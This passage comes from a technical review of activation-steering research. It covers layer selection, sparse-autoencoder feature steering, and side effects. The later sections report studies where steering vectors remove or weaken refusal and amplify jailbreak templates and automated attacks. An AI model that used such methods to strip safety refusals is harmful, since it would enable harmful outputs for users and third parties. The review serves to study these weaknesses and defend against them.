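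Even for the other three, a large probe gap does not establish Billa's suggestion that the encoding is nonlinear, because a concept could be encoded linearly along a direction that the unembedding does not use. Ordinary linear classifiers scored above 93 percent at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. Billa attributes this to the large number of dimensions (2,304), which also weakened the evidence from Braun's classifiers. But if the classifiers had to pick out the chosen answer, their scores have a simpler explanation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so always guessing "no" would have been right 98 percent of the time.

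Billa also measured each layer's sensitivity, meaning how much a small random push there changes the final logits. More sensitive layers tended to steer worse, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across the five families. This agrees with Azizi and colleagues' view that strong amplification makes steering erratic. However, sensitivity on the arithmetic prompts fell from layer 18 to layer 24 while A_lin rose, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Depth also accounts for some of the link between A_lin and steering. Their correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51 when Billa controlled for depth.

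### Which concepts can be steered

Billa combines the two measures into three regimes:

| A_mlp | A_lin | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not yet represent the answer. | No steering method works. |
| High | Low | The answer is present but not aligned with the output. | A difference of means fails, though another method, such as amplifying an SAE feature, might work. |
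| High | High | The answer is aligned with the output. | A difference of means works. |

To test the prediction across concepts, Billa wrote 25 families with matching templates and two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, or even or odd. In five models, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Across the original mixed families, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa attributes the weaker correlation to differences in the number of answers and prompt format. That may be right, but the concepts people want to steer in practice also differ in these ways.

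Some of the high correlation comes from concepts that the lens could not detect at any layer and that also did not steer. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 or more in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, "solid or liquid" had a lower peak than "plant or animal" (0.21 versus 0.49) but a larger steering effect (14.6 points versus 3.8).

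Billa's main example contrasts continent, which has a peak A_lin of about 0.7, with parity (even or odd), which has about 0.02. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the answer by 77 points, while steering parity did almost nothing. In Gemma 2 2B, the A_lin values are much closer, at 0.41 for continent and 0.27 for parity. Yet steering still raised the probability by 19.8 points for continent and only 0.6 for parity, so A_lin alone would have been misleading about parity.

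Billa explains the parity result by applying the unembedding to the steering vector d itself. If C stands for the rescaling and unembedding together, then approximately

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the vector should help only if C(d) gives the target token a high score. In Gemma, the target continent ranked third in the whole vocabulary, whereas the parity answer ranked about 15,000th. The parity vector therefore did not point at the word it was meant to produce. It was also only an eighth as long as the continent vector, and Billa did not equalise their lengths, so a weaker push could account for part of the difference.

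### Refusal and emotion

The evidence is weaker in the last few layers, where A_lin comes close to measuring the outcome it predicts. Billa measured success as a rise in the probability of the next token, and A_lin measures whether the unembedding already yields that token. The model has little computation left to do in those layers, so adding a vector that points at "Paris" raises the score of "Paris" almost directly.

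A comparison with the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, supports this reading. The tuned lens is better than the raw lens at showing when a concept first emerges, but it was worse at choosing where to steer. In four of the five families, steering at the layer it chose produced between −2 and 88 percent of the best possible effect. Billa attributes this to the raw lens measuring exactly what steering uses, a reasonable explanation for a vector that promotes one word.

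Many behaviours can't be captured by a single word, so *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) had to substitute a fixed set of refusal and compliance tokens to calculate A_lin for refusal. Billa's own refusal experiment, on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Steering had no effect, or a small unwanted one, at layers 0 to 2, but it worked well from layer 8 onwards. Steering refusal therefore worked well in the middle of the network, where steering facts had failed. Azizi and colleagues got their best refusal results at layer 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral.

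Billa's middle regime seems to fit one behaviour beyond single-word facts. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear probe could detect failures in medical question answering, but steering did not correct the answers. The researchers applied the unembedding to the steering direction and found incoherent changes to the logits. For refusal, by contrast, they note that the same operation typically brings up words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

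Emotion is a harder case for the rule. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered models that take text, sound and images, and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the passages the models wrote. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which has 28 layers, the best single layer to steer was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. At those layers the emotion word typically ranked around ten-thousandth or lower in the logit lens, and it jumped to the top only at layer 23. A rule based on A_lin would have picked layer 23 or later, but steering had almost no effect from layer 25 onwards.

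Choosing the layer by a trained probe's accuracy worked even worse. The probe recognised emotions best at layer 27, but steering towards joy there raised the classifier's score by 2 points, the same as a random direction. Wang, Dang and colleagues report that steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times stronger, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering one. The ratio was about seven when only one layer was steered in each case.

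They also conclude that the best steering layer sits at a similar depth in all three models, between 48 and 74 percent of the way up. The evidence from the third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, is weak. Steering it at four layers together raised joy by 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, so the layer that scored best may have done so mostly by chance.

On this evidence, a layer where a trained classifier detects a concept well may be useless for steering, as Billa also found. The two studies reached different conclusions about the logit lens, perhaps because they measured different outcomes. Steering towards one particular word can work at a late layer, while steering towards a joyful tone has to affect the choice of many words, and the model may need more layers after the edit to determine which words fit. Neither study tested the same vector on both kinds of outcome.

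The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best one for steering within a single layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best probing direction with the difference of means. Their cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the probing direction could be applied at only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength for the same side effects. If only the probing direction's component along the difference of means affects behaviour, multiplying these figures gives an effect roughly one third to two thirds as large as that of steering with the difference of means.

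### An earlier warning from edited facts

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights had already run into this problem in 2023. They often located a fact by causal tracing, which starts by adding noise to the subject of a prompt. Adding noise to "Space Needle", for instance, lowered the probability that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) would name Seattle as its city from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. A large recovery suggested that those layers carried the fact.

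Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results show where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gave correctly and replaced each with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

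One reason is that ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing predicted success hardly any better with other editing methods, or when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. The link was closest when they forced the model to give the right answer to a scrambled prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

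An edit at one layer may override what the model has built up at other layers, so a fact may be editable at many sites besides those that causal tracing identifies. If so, causal tracing can correctly locate a fact without helping researchers choose where to edit it.

### Searching for a layer

Other methods were built on the assumption that a location that works in one model has a counterpart in others. *Steering off Course* examined three of these. The first, DoLa, uses the logit lens to compare an early layer with the final one and favours tokens whose probability grows between them. This depends on factual knowledge building up gradually across layers. In the models tested, however, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so the comparison gave little information about which answer was right. DoLa raised accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA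 from 26 to 32 percent in the original Llama 7B, made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and lowered it from 44 to 39 percent in Qwen 2 72B.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task, such as naming capital cities, into a vector that should make the model do the task without the examples. The researchers tried every layer for each combination of model and task. Task vectors reached 90 percent of the accuracy that five worked examples gave in only 35 percent of combinations. Function vectors reached that level in 20 percent of combinations with the default settings and 52 percent after a wider search. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked.

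Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a small number of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) carry each task. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving as more were added, up to 512.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that much of steering's apparent unreliability comes from failing to find the right settings. They steered three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters towards 20 concepts, such as apathy or constant talk of cooking, and had a language model score the free-form answers. The best layer depended on the concept, so a study that uses one layer for all concepts can make a usable vector look ineffective.

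To shorten the search, they measured how closely the activation differences at each layer agreed in direction at the last token of the prompt, then searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. On average, this cut the number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 and barely changed the best score. But it noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points out of 100.

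But even after a thorough search, some concepts were harder to steer than others. When a concept's activation differences were similar within each question but pointed in different directions across questions, the concept took longer to tune and ended with a lower score. So part of the difficulty comes from the concept itself, as Braun's results on disagreement between training examples also suggest.

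The best layer may differ between inputs even for the same concept. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) reused 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets and the same two models. Choosing the best layer separately for each question increased average steerability by 55 percent in Llama 2 7B and 86 percent in Qwen 1.5 14B. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' search, which looked for the layer with the best average over a whole dataset.

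These gains are upper limits, because picking the highest of 32 or 40 noisy measurements for each question would produce some improvement by chance. Still, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt alone, and its choices consistently beat a fixed layer on new questions. Some of the anti-steering that remains after choosing the layer with the best average effect may therefore come from steering particular inputs at the wrong layer.

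Nobody has yet found a dependable shortcut for choosing the layer. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on six persona traits in five models. In three of the models, picking the single layer where the two groups of examples were best separated gave worse results than picking a layer at random. In Qwen2.5 3B, steering at the best-separated layer lowered the probability of the intended answer to 61.1 percent, from 64.3 percent without steering. Separation is more useful for predicting which traits will steer well.

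Their own score favours layers where the activation differences are widely spread, which is nearly the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues look for. When they steered all the chosen layers at once, the standard version of this score beat the established method LayerNavigator in seven of 15 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in one. A version that used only the directions of the differences won ten and lost four. If two nearly opposite scores can both improve on simple baselines, neither clearly shows what makes a layer suitable.

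### The text and token position behind the vector

The text and token position that supply a steering vector's activations can matter as much as the layer, and a search over layers alone does not test them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compared six sources on four kinds of target, including mentioning a given object, adopting a style and refusing, and reported each source's best result over a range of layers and strengths. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour, without the prompt.

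Averaging over the prompt and the answer together gave 42.6 percent, which seems to conflict with the idea that the best signal comes just before the behaviour begins. The researchers think this is because an answer in a certain style also contains many moments when the model is about to continue in that style. To test this, they removed the part of these vectors that lay along a direction taken from the moment before the behaviour. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. This may also be why Robertson and colleagues got better steering from activations averaged over a response than from those at the end of the prompt, since their responses followed prompts that asked for the behaviour.

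The activation just before an answer also reflects things unrelated to the target, such as the question and the chat format. The researchers therefore ran each prompt a second time without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour, keeping the final question and the opening words of the answer, and subtracted the second activation from the first. This raised the success rate of mean vectors over the usual subtraction of negative examples, from 60 to 86 percent in Gemma 2 9B, from 35 to 55 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 58 to 73 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. These figures also come from the best layer and strength in each case, so a user who had to choose both in advance would probably see lower ones.

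## Sparse autoencoder features that detect a concept but do not control it

Researchers who steer with SAE features have to choose a feature as well as a layer. They usually choose the feature by reading the text that activates it, and assume that amplifying it will make the model write about the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked this way, but when researchers tested hundreds of features, the results were much worse on average.

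### AxBench

Earlier comparisons of steering covered only a few methods on small problems. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a larger benchmark that also includes prompting and fine-tuning. Its main test uses the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, with 500 concepts at layer 20 and 500 at layer 31. Each concept is paired with an SAE feature whose label describes it.

The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions for each concept. Five of them serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. A second language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades:

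score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. A fluent answer about baseball that ignores the question therefore earns nothing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, list these average scores from AxBench:

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept. | 1.075 | 1.072 |
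| LoReFT | Training produces a small edit to the activations. | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training combines detecting the concept with steering towards it. | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Training adds a small set of extra weights. | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | The vector is the gap between two average activations. | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, by label | The feature is the one whose label matches the concept. | 0.191 | 0.140 |
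| SAE, by detection | The feature is the one that best detects the concept in labelled examples. | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAE features scored lower than every other method, including difference of means. Some of this shortfall is common to simple steering vectors in general, since difference of means also did badly and barely beat SAE features at layer 31. The harmonic mean also penalises side effects heavily, which puts steering at a disadvantage to prompting.

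The last row is the most direct test of whether a feature that detects a concept also controls it. A feature's label can be wrong, so Wu and colleagues also tried the feature that best distinguished examples with the concept from those without it, but the score barely changed.

### Input features and output features

The way developers train an SAE gives no guarantee that its features will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss for the SAEs they used, which come from the same public collection for Gemma 2, as

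L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

A sparse autoencoder's training loss combines the error in rebuilding the activation with a penalty for each feature used. Neither term depends on what the model writes next. A direction can therefore be useful for describing activations even if later layers don't use it in a way that matches its label.

Arad and colleagues proposed that features play two roles. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, while output features mainly influence the tokens it produces. To tell them apart, they applied the unembedding to each feature's decoder direction and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that appear in this list.

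The output score takes one more run of the model. Arad and colleagues gave it the neutral prompt "In my experience," amplified the feature strongly, and found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. They then computed

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The listed tokens are unlikely after a neutral prompt, so the second value is close to zero and can be left out.

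One feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a story about a woman. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a "hair" feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

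The "primary" example suggests why a good detector can steer badly. If a feature records that the current word is "primary", later layers may use it to predict the next word, so amplifying it promotes whatever usually follows "primary". Arad and colleagues saw the same effect in some features that scored highly on both measures, such as a "contact" feature that made the model write about "lenses" when amplified.

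They scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. The middle layers may still be useful for steering, because the output score only detects features that promote particular words straight away. Like Billa's A_lin, it could miss a feature that changes tone or refusal through several later layers.

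### How much better selection recovers

Steering with a feature produced an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of its listed tokens per 20-token passage when features were not selected. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised the average to 1.1 to 1.4, while discarding the same number at random did not help. Selection also helped among late-layer features alone, so the benefit did not come only from choosing features at the right depth. However, the test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success are based on the same tokens.

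AxBench is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues repeated it and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, which gave averages of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Their own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and only 21 percent at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores AxBench had reported, 0.191 and 0.140.

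They suggest that the higher starting point came from a different sample of instructions or from unstable grading. The order of averaging could also explain it. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each grade over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. Scored one at a time, both get zero. Averaging first gives grades of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

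Discarding features also discards their concepts, so the selected SAE features were tested on an easier set than the other methods, which had to steer towards all the concepts. The selected features still scored below LoRA at both layers and about half as high as prompting.

### Wrong labels and split concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the features. Language models write most SAE labels from examples of text that activates a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in a post, looked for features whose activity matched a tag, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a minimum output score.

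On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. This fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' explanation, because without that score the features were chosen only for detecting a topic, yet steering with them could still produce it.

Differences in feature selection and tuning may explain why this result seems to conflict with the last row of the AxBench table, where choosing by detection did not help. AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the best matches among many features and many tags. A very good match may mean that the SAE has captured a common, simple topic, which is likely to steer well. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on the original ones, which suggests that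 the topics were easier. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature, which they say AxBench did not do.

An SAE may also divide a concept among several features, so that amplifying one changes only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering on several tasks. Features with directions similar to a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that adding these related features could help.

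Steering with a combination of features can work. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose sets of features to bring the pattern of active features closer to the pattern in a target kind of text. The aim was to make Llama 3.1 8B ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives, when the prompt didn't mention that type. At the best steering strength, more than 90 percent of the questions were of the intended type for four of the seven types. Fluency fell when the strength was too high.

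### Two early studies of side effects

Some features do produce the intended behaviour but also change other things. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

Within the range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it did not appear to be active in text about immigration. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, even though its label would have made it the obvious choice for steering answers about immigration.

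Another feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. Anthropic notes that its automatic labels describe the topic of the text that activates a feature, not the direction in which the feature will shift the model's output. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives, however, reduced bias in all nine categories tested.

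The side effects may not be specific to SAE features. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave the unsteered model written opinions on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose the anti-immigration answer 16 percent of the time with a prompt that generally supported abortion rights, and 51 percent with one that generally opposed them. The two topics are evidently linked in the model, so a feature that changes answers on both may be reproducing that link. Even if it is, the assumption of independence still fails for someone who wants to change answers on only one topic.

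In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that controls refusal, using a response in which Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 SAE features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers amplified candidates from this set on 250 other prompts and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently. So they had already checked that the feature could control refusal before the main tests, in which they fixed its activation at 10 or 12.

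| | No steering | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Accuracy dropped because the steered model gave wrong answers, and the researchers found no refusals of the test questions. On the multiple-choice test, the model picked option C far more often than any other. The harm isn't specific to refusal, since a feature for Western philosophy did even more damage in some tests and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 60 to 80 percent while mathematics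 accuracy fell from 79 to 61 percent.

### Features with close neighbours

An SAE's dictionary is so large that its directions overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 10 units of one also moves the activation 2 units along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this overlap predicts how hard a feature is to steer.

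For each feature, they calculated its neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones. This calculation needs only the SAE's weights. They then steered with 75 to 300 features per experiment, chosen because they were more active on safety-related prompts, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

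Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed smaller steering coefficients. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546, at layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. At layer 36 it weakened to −0.327, and 46 of the 100 features never reached the threshold. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was −0.288 at layer 20, −0.512 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24. Steering at layer 24 mostly produced broken text, so the tested strengths may have been unsuitable there.

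The correlations in Llama 3.1 8B were only about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, there was no relation among the features that worked, but the features that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded. Density also explained almost none of the variation in the exact coefficient, so it is useful only for ranking features.

Khan and colleagues think that steering a crowded feature also moves its neighbours. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. If this explanation is right, a low coefficient doesn't show that a feature controls refusal well by itself, because steering it may move many related features at once. The same overlap would cause side effects where the neighbours represent something else. Khan and colleagues left the link between crowding and side effects to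 later work, and it is still untested.

### Comparing sparse and dense interventions fairly

Supporters of SAE steering hope that changing a few selected features will disturb a model less than adding a "dense" vector, such as a difference of means. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that whether it does can depend on how the dense vector is applied.

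The main experiment removed refusal from Gemma 2 9B. The sparse method switched off the 400 to 1,600 features at layer 20 whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. The dense method steered along the refusal direction. An answer counted as a success only if it was both harmful and coherent, because very strong interventions produced gibberish that an automated judge sometimes marked as unsafe.

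At the lower strengths, the two methods harmed the model's other abilities about equally when their success rates were the same. Luo and colleagues then compared them at equal levels of disturbance, measured as the relative change in each token's activation. The table gives the sparse method's success rate minus the dense method's, in percentage points.

| Approximate size of the change | Dense steering at all layers | Dense steering at layer 20 | Dense steering at layer 20, using only directions available to the SAE features |
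|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

The sparse method looks better in the first comparison because the dense method spreads the same total change over all 42 layers. When both act only at layer 20, the dense method is better, and all the differences except the −0.6 are statistically significant. Luo and colleagues still call the sparse method more surgical for removing a behaviour, but these results don't support that for Gemma 2 9B. The sparse method also did much better than all-layer steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but Luo and colleagues did not run the single-layer comparison in those models, so the same mismatch could explain the advantage there.

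Sparse interventions can also damage a model's other abilities. Switching off 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 70 to 38 percent. In the 2-billion-parameter model, switching off the refusal features lowered mathematics accuracy by 44 to 50 points more than dense steering did. After 1,600 features were switched off, one judge rated 48 percent of the answers as harmful, while a second, which checked whether the answer carried out the request, rated under 1 percent as harmful.

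Single features had little control over refusal. The feature most closely associated with refusal was much more active on prompts that the 9-billion-parameter model refused than on those it answered, yet switching it off raised the success rate to no more than 4 percent. This is evidence against assuming that a feature that detects a concept well also controls it, although other features may have made up for the missing one.

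Luo and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, adding refusal to make Gemma 2 9B safer. Dense steering and amplifying SAE features could both reduce the share of harmful answers from 91 to 30 percent. At that level, dense steering lowered mathematics accuracy by 3 points, while amplifying SAE features lowered it by 19, a side effect similar in kind to the one O'Brien and colleagues had found in Phi-3 Mini.

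## Steering for tone or helpfulness that weakens refusal

O'Brien and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found that making a model refuse more can make it worse at mathematics. Vectors made for other purposes can also change what a model refuses. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot, or one that always answers in a certain format, has little reason to test it on harmful requests. Three studies ran such tests and found that vectors for personality traits, vectors for helpfulness and formatting, and random vectors could all weaken refusal.

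### Personality vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) used CAA to make vectors for nine traits with no explicit connection to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, coordinating with other AI systems and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. They gave the models each request on its own and inside two simple attack templates, A and B, whose wording discourages refusal.

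Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. (The paper writes these differences between rates as percentages.) The average change was much smaller, especially without an attack. The table gives the average size of the change in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Model | Request alone | Template A | Template B |
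|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

In one of the paper's examples, a single vector raises the attack success rate in Qwen2.5 14B from 4 to 42 percent with no attack. This doesn't fit well with these averages, since the typical change without an attack is under 15 points according to the paper's text.

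A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it would change attack success. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, which makes sense because both make a model more accommodating. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model reduced them. Such changes in refusal would have been hard to detect from tests of general knowledge, because most scores moved by less than 5 points, although one moved by 8.5 in Llama 2 and another by 12.3 in Qwen2.5 7B.

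### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. The arithmetic is the same as for overlapping SAE features. A steering vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 to the refusal direction moves the activation 10 × (−0.2) = −2 units along that direction, where the negative sign means away from refusal. A coefficient of 1.5 increases the shift to 3 units away from refusal.

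This could also explain why steering and attacks strengthen each other. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's position along r is above 5, and a harmful request usually puts it at 8. Steering lowers it to 6, and the model still refuses. An attack that lowers it by 2 also fails on its own. Together they lower it to 4, and the model complies.

To test the explanation, the researchers compared each vector's cosine with how fast attack success changed as the coefficient rose. Under template A, the cosine accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between traits in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, the correlation was only 0.15, but steering barely changed that model's results under template A, so there was little to predict. Its correlation was −0.82 without an attack and −0.94 under template B.

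These correlations are strong, but each comes from only nine vectors. The relation was much steeper in larger models. In Qwen2.5 32B, a 0.1 decrease in cosine went with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of coefficient, compared with fewer than 4 in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Another possibility is that the larger models' steering vectors were longer, since cosine doesn't depend on length.

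A more direct test removed the overlap. In the example, subtracting the 2 units along r leaves a vector of length √(100 − 4) ≈ 9.8, which still has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. If overlap were the whole cause, this small correction would eliminate the effect on refusal. In the experiment, removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B under template A, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

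So overlap predicts which vectors weaken refusal much better than it explains how much they weaken it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. The cosine may also correlate with another property of these nine vectors that weakens refusal more than the overlap does.

### Vectors for compliance and formatting

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested vectors that a developer might use. They made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. They made a second vector, for answering in JSON (a text format that programs can read), from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They tested both vectors in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

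Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama 2's output from 61 to 74 percent. But on 400 harmful requests with no attack applied, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent (an appendix table gives 4 and 36 percent), and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from zero to 11.5 percent. Under an automated attack that repeatedly rewords requests, Llama 2's rate rose from 77 percent without steering to 95 percent with the compliance vector and 89 percent with the JSON vector.

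The compliance result is not very surprising, because that vector is the reverse of a refusal vector and its training examples included no harmful requests that could be contrasted with harmless ones. The JSON result is more surprising, but the evidence for it is weaker. On another set of harmful requests, the JSON vector lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points according to one automatic judge, but by only 3 to 5 points according to a second. Even without steering, one judge scored 25 percent of Llama 3's responses as refusals and the other scored 86 percent.

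Including harmful requests in the training examples prevented most of the damage. Xiong and colleagues made another vector from 50 harmless requests paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals, and tested it in Llama 3.

| | No steering | Compliance vector | Vector from mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without an attack | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success under the automated attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |
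| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |

It is harder to say whether the new vector keeps the benefit of the old one, because Llama 3 refused so few harmless requests to begin with. Gemma, which refused 18 percent of them, would have been a better test.

### The first words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues think that steering does its damage in the first few tokens of the answer. Earlier work had suggested that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer splits into two parts:

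P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(the rest, given the first k tokens)

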